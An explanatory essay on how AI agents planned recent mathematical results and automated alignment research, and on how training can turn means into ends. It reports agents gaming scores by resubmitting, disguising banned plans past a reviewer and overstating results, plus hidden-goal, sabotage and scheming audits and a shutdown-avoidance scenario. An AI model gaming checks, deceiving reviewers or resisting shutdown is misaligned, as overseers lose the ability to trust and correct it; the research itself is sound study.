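People chose the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, and on 1 September they began trying a new internal model on every open prize problem and a few others. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two that would rule out infinite speeds and two that would establish them, and staff gave different versions to different groups of agents. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the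 internet and send messages within their group.

Staff also set some easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents answered it in about 50 hours, which surprised the staff. The staff then decided Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other prize problems, and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had received this help and finished about 88 hours after the launch. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

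People set the problem of solving the version of Navier–Stokes without friction, apparently as one more problem on a list. Although it looks like a typical subgoal, it became a step towards Navier–Stokes only when they saw its solution.

The agents must have made the smaller decisions themselves, because they sent 2.7 million messages in 88 hours while working on Navier–Stokes. That is more than eight a second, too many for anyone to direct one by one. Each of the roughly 10,000 agents sent about 270 messages and produced about 13 million fragments of text on average. OpenAI's account does not describe how the agents in a group shared the work or gave up on an approach. OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort cost "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026).

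The controversy is partly about who had the central idea. Most experts leave the outside force out of the problem, but the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa realised that it might make the equations break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took up their approach with the help of Anthropic's models. Scientific American reports that on 15 August the pair used it to prove that the Euler equations can break down. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing about this unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release. It says it is unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

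Choosing the approach is much of the planning, so the dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for planning. They could have arrived at the force without a leak, because the official statement includes versions with a force, and staff had assigned groups to those versions. They could also have read Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, if the stored copy of the internet included it.

### One model directing sixty others

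A less famous result is much better documented. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important zeros of the zeta function (the places where its value is zero) lie on one vertical line. This function describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Before the summer of 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on the line. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised this minimum to 67.2% in August, three months before the proof of the full hypothesis.

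Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas in a first session, and all failed. In a second session, one copy of Claude launched and coordinated about 60 others as sub-agents.

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* is Claude's account of the second session, compiled from the logs. The coordinator did almost no mathematics. It wrote each sub-agent a brief with a target, some earlier reports to read and usually a forecast of the result. Most briefs also told the sub-agent to test its idea on a similar function for which the hypothesis is known to be false, because an argument that "proves" the hypothesis there must contain a mistake. The sub-agents couldn't see one another or the main conversation. When one reported back, the coordinator told Sumner the findings and decided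 what to launch next.

Almost everything failed for most of the first day. About 21 hours in, Sumner asked for "more ideas and directions". The coordinator described seven, most of them based on what sub-agents had found that day, and launched four. It planned explicitly in writing, giving reasons for and against them. For example, it noted that one was unlikely to succeed but had an enormous potential payoff.

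One direction came from an earlier failure. A sub-agent had tried to construct an object that would prove the hypothesis, but the object's signs came out wrong. Twelve hours later, the coordinator realised that the signs might carry information. Certain matrices can be calculated from the primes alone, without knowing where the zeros are. Each zero on the line gives such a matrix at most one positive eigenvalue, a number that describes how the matrix stretches space. Zeros off the line come in pairs, and each pair gives at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The coordinator asked a new sub-agent, E2, to limit how many zeros could be off the line by counting the negative eigenvalues.

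Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is a transcript of E2's work. Fifty minutes in, before running any calculation, E2 argued that the number of negative eigenvalues would be zero in every range it could compute, so the plan was useless. An hour and a half later it wrote out a different argument, which counts the positive ones. Suppose there are P positive eigenvalues and N zeros in total, with n different zeros on the line and m pairs off it. Then

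P ≤ n + m and N ≥ n + 2m, so n ≥ 2P − N

E2 used the primes to argue that P is at least about three quarters of N, which implies that at least half of the zeros lie on the line.

Wentworth did something similar after his failed proof. E2 was using the negative eigenvalues only to show that most zeros are on the line, and when they turned out to be useless, it counted the positive ones instead, which nobody had told it to do. But the transcript doesn't include the model's private reasoning, and the new argument appeared after about 37 minutes with almost no output. More than an hour earlier, E2 had added a column to one of its programs, without explaining why, that measured how many eigenvalues were provably positive. It may have compared several ways forward, or it may have noticed that a side calculation was useful.

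The coordinator told Sumner "my prior is that it's wrong". Within ten minutes it had launched three sub-agents to look for errors in different parts of the proof and forbidden them to read one another's work. One of them found a real gap and suggested a fix.

Sumner then wrote "Push it to 2/3", a request that the coordinator had predicted three minutes earlier. The coordinator saw two ways to do this and assigned a sub-agent to each. In its brief to the sub-agent that succeeded, it correctly identified what E2's argument had lost but recommended the wrong tool for recovering it. The sub-agent ran experiments that contradicted the brief, and proved a short inequality that the brief hadn't suggested. Four minutes after saving the proof, the sub-agent was shut down by a technical fault. The coordinator read its files, checked the proof line by line, and restarted it with a list of the remaining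 steps.

Of the 60 launches, two produced the central ideas, 30 led to nothing useful, and 13 were for checking. Sub-agents also launched four helpers of their own, including one to look for flaws in the work of the sub-agent that launched it. After Claude finished, two Anthropic mathematicians validated the result, two outside experts examined the paper, and Claude worked with another employee to produce a version in Lean.

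In its account of its own part in the discovery, Claude corrects several of the coordinator's claims, including one that credited a repair to the wrong sub-agent. It also notes that the coordinator's forecasts of how to make both key steps were wrong. These corrections are some evidence that Claude did not take too much credit. The transcript of E2's run reproduces its brief and notes in full, so outsiders can check that part of the account.

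### Results with a thinner record

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map can be undone if its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. In July 2026 Alpöge posted a counterexample he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it can't be undone.

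Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the problem. The model worked on it during the football World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Anthropic says the prompt included encouragement like Sumner's. The answer was easy to check. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with another proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry is dated 20 July, the same day as the announcement they credit.

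Finding the counterexample was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel, but the three polynomials that make up the map have only 360 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map, so a simple loop of random changes is also an unlikely route. This doesn't show that the model planned, because it might have recognised a useful structure from something it had read. Mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation only afterwards. Mathew told Fortune (2026) that current models give you the "how" of a proof without the "why".

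In November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture that Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in the late 2000s. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random data, if you measure speed by how many times the computer looks at the data. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that most experts hadn't believed in such speedups.

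PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits the company's own research system, which ran copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. David Turturean built the system, gave it the problem and checked the results, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The system had a complete proof on the third day. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) adds that PSI then used the system on related problems and improved the result twice. AI models wrote the theorem statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean code. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one Aaronson and Ambainis meant. Neither news report describes how the system divided the work or changed course, so this case shows little about planning.

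The person did more when Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself in November. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key later steps, and Alpöge admitted he didn't yet fully understand some of them. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called this "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

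| Result | Who chose the problem | Who divided the work | Who responded to dead ends | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI staff | Staff between groups, probably agents within them | Staff moved agents and shared findings; agents probably did the rest | Lean |
| Zeros of the zeta function | Sumner | Coordinating copy of Claude | Coordinator and sub-agents, with Sumner urging them on | Mathematicians and Lean |
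| Jacobian conjecture | Mathew | Unclear | Unclear | Short calculation |
| Aaronson–Ambainis | Turturean | Unclear | Unclear | Turturean and Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge | Alpöge, then Claude | Alpöge chose the route; Claude found later steps | Lean and two expert groups |

In all five cases a person chose the problem. The zeta result comes closest to an exception, because Sumner had asked for a proof of the whole hypothesis and Claude proved something else along the way.

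### Where checking is slow

AI's performance in mathematics may be a misleading guide to what it can do in the rest of science. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, but think current systems can't do so in the natural sciences. The difference is how quickly and reliably errors can be detected. A proof checker gives a result within seconds. In the search for new battery materials, it takes hours to calculate even an approximate value for a material's stability, and trying to make the material can take months and produce results that need interpreting.

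They point out that in well-known successes with drugs and crystals, people specified the problem, provided the data and defined success. An AI can search for a battery material that conducts ions well, but somebody has to decide whether conductivity matters more than, say, ease of manufacture. That decision comes before anyone starts the scaffold, so improving the scaffold doesn't help with it.

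Bisht and colleagues also doubt that these systems handle dead ends well. Scientists rarely publish failed experiments, so models see few examples of people abandoning an idea. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ding and Li in which language models doing simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed signs that they should drop a hypothesis. E2 dropped its assigned route within an hour, which suggests that a 2026 model can sometimes avoid this weakness, at least in mathematics.

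When researchers asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses, the answers were very similar. The researchers think that training models to give answers people like pushes the models towards the consensus. If so, 10,000 copies of one model may explore far fewer ideas than 10,000 scientists would. OpenAI's staff encouraged their groups of agents to try diverse approaches, so people did this part of the planning too.

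Anthropic's search for new enzymes shows how hard it can be to establish who did what. In September 2026 the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Rodríguez Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see those conversations.

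If Mestre is right about the guidance, people did more of the planning than the phrase "Claude-led" implies. The check was also incomplete, because in early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes did. The agents could search databases in a day, but finding out what an enzyme does takes laboratory work.

### Choosing experiments in AI research

AI research is somewhere between mathematics and biology. Its experiments run on computers, but they can be expensive, and their results aren't always easy to interpret.

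In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

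Because the coding agent stays the same, the comparison between models comes close to isolating the skill of deciding what to do next. It supports the idea that good choices save trials, but it measures how good the choices are, not how the model makes them. A model might compare several experiments by what each would reveal, or recognise a promising one immediately, as Newell thought experts do with familiar problems.

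Inventing something new was much harder. Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). Two newer models, which already knew about the method, did better but didn't fully solve the task.

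Kirgis and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents two research questions that people had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

These studies suggest that an agent can carry out a long series of steps and still not discover much, so planning isn't enough. They also show why it matters who checks the work. The models in Epoch AI's test overstated their results in their write-ups. AI research and much alignment research have no equivalent of Lean to reject exaggerated claims.

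### Whether the agents had to plan

The zeta run provides the clearest evidence on the claim that an AI must set subgoals nobody gave it. Without being asked, the coordinator looked for flaws in its own sub-agent's proof and rescued a sub-agent that had crashed, and E2 counted positive eigenvalues. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, treats this arrangement as normal, with scientists setting the goals and agents pursuing subgoals that serve them.

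Developers often ask models to plan and set subgoals. Scientific American reports that the prompt behind one of OpenAI's proofs told the model to delegate its work to as many as 64 agents in parallel. To do that, a model has to decide what each agent should work on. Its subgoals therefore came partly from how people chose to run it, and they might have got the same proof another way.

The two zeta sessions allow a rough comparison. In the first, around a thousand short-lived agents worked in a pipeline that generated ideas and then tried to refute them, but nothing from that session ended up in the eventual proof. In the second, the coordinator read each report and used it to decide what to try next, and 60 agents were enough. The coordinator's rereading of a failed attempt led to E2.

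This suggests that planning helped, but the sessions differed in other ways. The agents in the second session worked for much longer, and Sumner kept encouraging them. Each arrangement ran only once. The coordinator was wrong about how both key steps would work, so some of its success may have come from giving capable sub-agents enough time on a promising topic. A person or a fixed program might have done that nearly as well, although someone would still have had to see the value of the failed attempt.

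Moving the planning from the model to the scaffold may not be easy. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues in which the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation in scientific agents' success that the analysis could explain, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But these figures describe existing scaffolds, and a scaffold designed to plan for a model that doesn't might matter much more.

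The coordinator also didn't set itself the subgoal of keeping the project going. After the early failures, it told Sumner that locating the obstacle was not the same as finding a way past it. Sumner kept asking it to continue, mostly with messages such as "keep going", and Anthropic thinks this helped Claude get over its initial doubts. Sumner and Claude, taken as one system, wanted the result in Soares's behaviourist sense, and much of the persistence came from Sumner.

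That contribution would be easy to automate. A very short program could send "keep going" whenever the agents stopped, much like the single line of code that Yudkowsky said could make a planner dangerous. Wei and colleagues go further in their formal description of a fully autonomous AI scientist. It chooses its actions to maximise

I₀ + γI₁ + γ²I₂ + …

where each I is the information it expects to gain at one step, γ discounts later gains as it does later rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, and the sum never ends. If γ is close to 1, such a system would have the convergent instrumental goals of any program that tries to learn as much as possible over many years.

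## AI systems doing alignment research

Mathematicians can have AI write a proof and then run a program to check it. Whether people can hand alignment research to AI in the same way depends on how well they can tell good work from bad, which is much easier for some alignment research than for the rest.

### Three kinds of research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, such as how accurately a model predicts text, and people only have to check whether the number went up. Much AI development works this way, and so does some alignment research, such as work to make a model flatter its users less often.

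In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing, what explains the result, and what else that explanation predicts. His examples from alignment include the MONA experiments and the work on what happens inside Claude models as they answer. People have a good record of evaluating such work, because new data keep exposing bad ideas. He thinks alignment researchers are better placed than biologists here, since they can repeat an experiment at computer speed and record everything that happens inside the model.

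Conceptual research is work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Philosophy is the standard example. In alignment, it includes defining what an agent is, working out new ways AI could go wrong, and judging whether a body of evidence shows that a system is safe. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because people could test it with mathematics and observation. Where no such test exists, experts go on disagreeing for decades, and Carlsmith trusts human judgement much less.

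Improving a metric divides easily into short, checkable steps, because each attempt gets a score. An experiment in normal science also divides into steps, but judging whether the next one is worth running takes background knowledge. A conceptual argument can be written one paragraph at a time, but a paragraph may look fine until the whole argument fails. An AI looking for a replacement definition of corrigibility, as in Wentworth's example, would face this problem.

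Carlsmith hopes to automate the testable research first and use it to improve how people evaluate the rest. For example, developers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data and see which methods help physicists from other fields get the right answers from it. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the top human alignment researchers won't require major advances in untestable research.

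### Raising a score

The clearest successes so far are in improving a number. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude agents a problem that stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. A small model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model has to learn from those labels. The score is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

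where "student" is the larger model's accuracy after this training, "teacher" is the small model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is what the larger model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the score is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

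People chose the problem, built the data sets and gave each agent a vague direction, such as using tools for looking inside the model. The agents did the rest, including deciding what to try after a failure. Agents without different starting directions soon settled on similar ideas and scored only about three times as high as the people had.

Wen and colleagues also tried making the agents follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning, coding and training, and they did worse than with no fixed sequence. Agents that chose their own steps ran a small test of the assumption behind an idea before starting a full training run. The researchers noticed this during development and didn't confirm it at full scale, but it suggests that planning by the model helps more here than planning by the scaffold. They make a similar point against programs that, like AlphaEvolve, keep and vary whatever scores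 highest. An idea can score badly because of one wrong setting, and an agent that reads the training logs can fix the setting, whereas such a program might drop the idea.

The agents' results carried over only partly to new settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method, which the agents had developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

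The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. They could submit answers without limit, so some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and learned the correct label from whether the score rose. The researchers disqualified these entries. Anthropic says that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

### Fixing ten known failures

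A second study came closer to what a developer does before releasing a model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. For each kind, the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their improvements on three to five public tests. This makes it hard to do well by exploiting a single test, because a method that closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 5% on another gets 20%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 42.5%.

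Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure. In each attempt, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, ranked a few candidate methods, and wrote up the one it ranked highest before seeing any results from it. Another copy of Claude checked the code against the rules, which banned using test data or copying a stronger model's behaviour. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it.

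For each of the ten failures, the best method also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 alignment researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because each person had one try while the agents' result is the best of about 150 tries. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

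The agents started each attempt in a fresh session and learned about earlier ones from a file of what they had tried and how it had scored. This kind of research therefore seems to need little more than planning one attempt ahead, if a scaffold keeps the records and returns a reliable score. The agents weren't especially inventive. On flattery, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own unflattering answers.

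Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to get a banned plan past the reviewer by disguising it.

Finally, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. This time the agent could only write training data. In about 60 hours it produced some 2,400 examples, which brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This doesn't show that a weak AI can align a much stronger one, since the two models scored 156 and 158 on the study's measure of general ability. The agent was also working to raise the audit score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere than the results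 on the unseen tests.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

Auditing agents check other AIs for behaviour their developers don't know about. In 2025 Anthropic tried one on a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Under realistic conditions the agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, partly because it fixed on early guesses. The rate rose to 42% when many copies worked in parallel and an outer program pooled their findings, so this scaffold helped make up for the agent's difficulty revising early guesses.

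Such tests need models whose hidden behaviours the researchers already know. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 of them, with planted behaviours such as secret loyalties that the models don't admit to when asked. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the three models to hide their sabotage, so the result is little evidence that auditing would catch an AI that hides it.

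### Questions without a score

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions. One, from researchers who included UK AI Security Institute staff, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors.

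The agent's first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. It planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It then gave up its main claim when an early test found nothing, and built the paper around a negative result. AI reviewers kept rejecting its drafts, and it responded by adding caveats. The original researchers scored the paper 2 out of 6, a clear rejection. When the team repeated one of its two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same weaknesses appeared.

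When his proof failed, Wentworth asked what he had wanted the result for and looked for another way to achieve that. At the same point, the agent narrowed its claims. This fits Soares's view that open-ended research needs Wentworth's habit, but it leaves open whether an AI with that habit would be dangerous.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied AI agents that build benchmarks and found that humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. The agents also weren't good enough at finding reward hacks.

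| Task | What people decided | What the AI decided | Result | Beyond the test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a weak teacher (Wen and colleagues) | Problem, data, score, vague directions | Ideas, experiments, changes of course | 0.97, against 0.23 for people | Partly on new data; no clear gain on Sonnet 4 |
| Ten known failures (Chen and colleagues) | Failures, tests, rules | Methods and training data | 26% to 96% of the gap closed | Worked on unseen tests and larger models |
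| Finding saboteurs (Treutlein and colleagues) | Models to examine; a person shared the audit | Part of the investigation | Three out of three found, no false alarms | Covers only saboteurs that don't hide |
| Structure of personas (Kirgis and colleagues) | Question and budget | Nearly everything else | Rejected, 2 out of 6 | No main result to carry over |

### Convincing assessments that are wrong

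In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that if these agents improve enough to do most alignment research, their work could lead people to release a dangerous AI. They argue this could happen even if none of the agents is scheming, which they define as covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

One proposed plan is for each generation of AI to gather evidence about whether the next is safe. The end product is an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next AI isn't scheming. Producing this assessment requires judgements that people are systematically bad at and can't easily check.

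Researchers cannot test whether a powerful AI would do serious harm by giving it a real chance to, so they rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and have to guess how well these predict what the AI would do.

Another question is how to combine evidence. Suppose you initially think the new AI is equally likely to be scheming or not, and ten studies each test it. A safe AI always passes, and a scheming one passes each test one time in three. If the tests are independent, the chance that the AI is scheming after ten passes is about one in 59,000. But suppose the studies all report their results correctly but rely on the same theory of how AIs behave. If that theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a scheming AI passes every test when it is wrong, the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 9%, more than 5,000 times higher. It would still be about 9% after a hundred passes.

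Human researchers make both kinds of mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues think AI will make them harder to spot. Training rewards research that looks right to people, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Some won't resemble human errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, and they may produce more work than anyone can read carefully. Eventually they may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

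In other sciences, further research corrects such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, researchers may not discover the error until they see how an AI behaves after its release.

Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, but neither is ready. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but they can't confirm that it has unless they can judge the hard task. Or they could split a hard judgement into easier ones, but some of the pieces will still require judgement, and no existing method combines correlated pieces well.

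*Alignment is not solved* takes a more hopeful view, arguing that people needn't align a superintelligence themselves. They need only a model as good as they are at alignment research, and they will be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. At least for a while, this is a fair answer to the worry about arguments nobody can follow, but it doesn't help much when ten sound studies share a mistaken theory. Carlsmith adds that reviewers usually know a human colleague is trying to get the work right, but may not know this about an AI.

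He also accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to fit different kinds of evidence together. He expects that people may manage this without much AI help when they assess the first AI that matches top human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues think this is the step where the plan could fail.

Bowkis and colleagues fear that people will believe a wrong result about the next AI, whereas Soares fears what the AI doing the research might want. Their argument doesn't involve any of the four claims. The problem could arise even without a planner, since a simple loop could produce the ten studies, and a planner that set all its own subgoals would avoid it if its results came with a reliable check, as they do in Lean. Having people do the planning reduces the danger Soares describes but does little about theirs, and they even count steering a body of research among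 the judgements that people can't reliably check.

### Karnofsky's test

In 2023 Karnofsky suggested that Soares should reconsider his view if a silly or unreflective AI, built with the methods of the time, were the top contributor to sufficiently impressive alignment research. The research would have to be about as impressive as the 20th percentile of a list in Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*. The list includes Redwood Research's study of how a language model works out which person in a sentence receives something, the Alignment Research Center's report on getting a model to reveal what it knows, Wentworth's essay *The Plan*, and a paper by Collin Burns. The AI's work would also have to show an ability to push past the research frontier, without seeming to come from a "weird trick".

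The agents of 2026 meet the condition about silliness. One agent cut its planned 42 hours of exploration to about five, and others resubmitted identical work in case chance produced a better result. They meet the condition about training less closely, because developers now use much more reinforcement learning than in 2023.

The record falls short on the quality of the work. The agents that reached 0.97 invented their methods and ran the experiments, so they arguably contributed the most to the result. But Burns and colleagues had defined the problem and its score in 2023, and the agents' task was to raise the score. Bowkis and colleagues place inventing such a problem at a later stage of automation. Most of the work on Karnofsky's list either offers a new way of thinking about a question or explains something nobody had explained. The agent working on personas tried to do this kind of work,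 and the people who knew the subject best rejected its paper. That was one attempt by a mid-2026 model, and the team plans to repeat the exercise with newer ones. The results so far give Soares little reason to change his view.

Karnofsky would reconsider his view if AIs often led work worthy of *Science* or *Nature* but still produced nothing like the research on his list. In mathematics, AIs met the first condition in the second half of 2026, with results such as Claude's on the zeros of the zeta function. It is less clear that they have met it in other fields, as the dispute over Claude's enzymes suggests. The evidence has therefore begun to count against Karnofsky's view, but only for a few months, and alignment research could be lagging behind.

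A longer gap would also have two possible explanations. Soares would say that conceptual research needs habits of reflection that today's AIs lack. Carlsmith's division of research into three kinds suggests instead that AIs are good at whatever people can score, because developers can train them on the scores, and that nobody can score conceptual work. Philosophy might help show which explanation is right, because it also has no automatic checker like Lean. Carlsmith's essay already judged frontier models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. If AIs became first-rate philosophers while remaining as unreflective about their own aims as they seem now, Soares would find that hard to explain.

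Even an AI that matched the papers on Karnofsky's list might not impress Soares, because he has a low opinion of much of the alignment research that others admire. Fixing ten measurable failures would probably impress him no more, since he expects the trouble to come in situations very different from any that developers have tested. Neither he nor Karnofsky appears to have published a verdict since. Karnofsky thought only that Soares should be surprised if an unreflective AI wrote a paper like those on the list. He never claimed that many such papers would be enough to make advanced AI safe.

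## Tests for subgoals nobody asked for

The agents that worked on the zeta function and on alignment research set themselves many subgoals, nearly all of which ended with the task. The fourth claim is that some of the subgoals an inventive AI sets will be lasting or dangerous. An AI could reach such a subgoal by reasoning, for example if it works out that blocking a shutdown command would let it finish a sensor. It could also acquire one without reasoning, if training taught it to value a means for its own sake.

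### How a means can become an end

Developers often train an AI on a reward function learned from people's choices, and people choose many things because of what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. A learning method that can't tell these motives apart will reward the AI for choosing vegetables either way. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can turn out.

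Their example has three states. The agent starts in a waiting state, which earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches a second state, the means, which costs it 1. From there it can go on to the third state, the end that people actually want, which earns M. Then it returns to the waiting state. An agent that always moves on earns an average per step of

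ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, that is about 0.97. Suppose the learned reward for the second state is 5 instead of −1, because people are pleased to see the agent get that far. An agent that stays there gets a learned reward of 5 at every step. If it moved on, it would average only about 1.03, because it has to wait about 100 steps before each new attempt. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 at every step, the lowest possible.

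A much smaller error would cause the same problem. Marklund and colleagues describe the learned reward as a mixture of the true reward and the value of each state, which is roughly the reward people can expect from that state onwards. With the numbers above, a mixture containing only 3% value makes the agent stay. They prove that any fixed share of value is enough if M is large enough and ε small enough. They also prove that a common way of learning rewards produces a reward made up entirely of value if people compare single steps and take the future into account.

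Something similar happened in a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues think the same error could make an AI avoid shutdown. If people want the AI to turn itself off and its reward function also rewards each step toward shutdown, it might keep taking those steps and never shut down.

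The trap is likely when an agent can reach its goal only rarely but can stay at a step toward it indefinitely. Research often meets both conditions, since a team invents a particular sensor once but can always run another test or ask for more computing power. Developers would soon notice an agent stuck on a ladder, but an agent that keeps gathering data may look diligent. MONA should avoid the trap if its overseers judge well, because an agent trained on only the current step's reward gains nothing by staying where it could collect more later.

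### The limits that come with a subgoal

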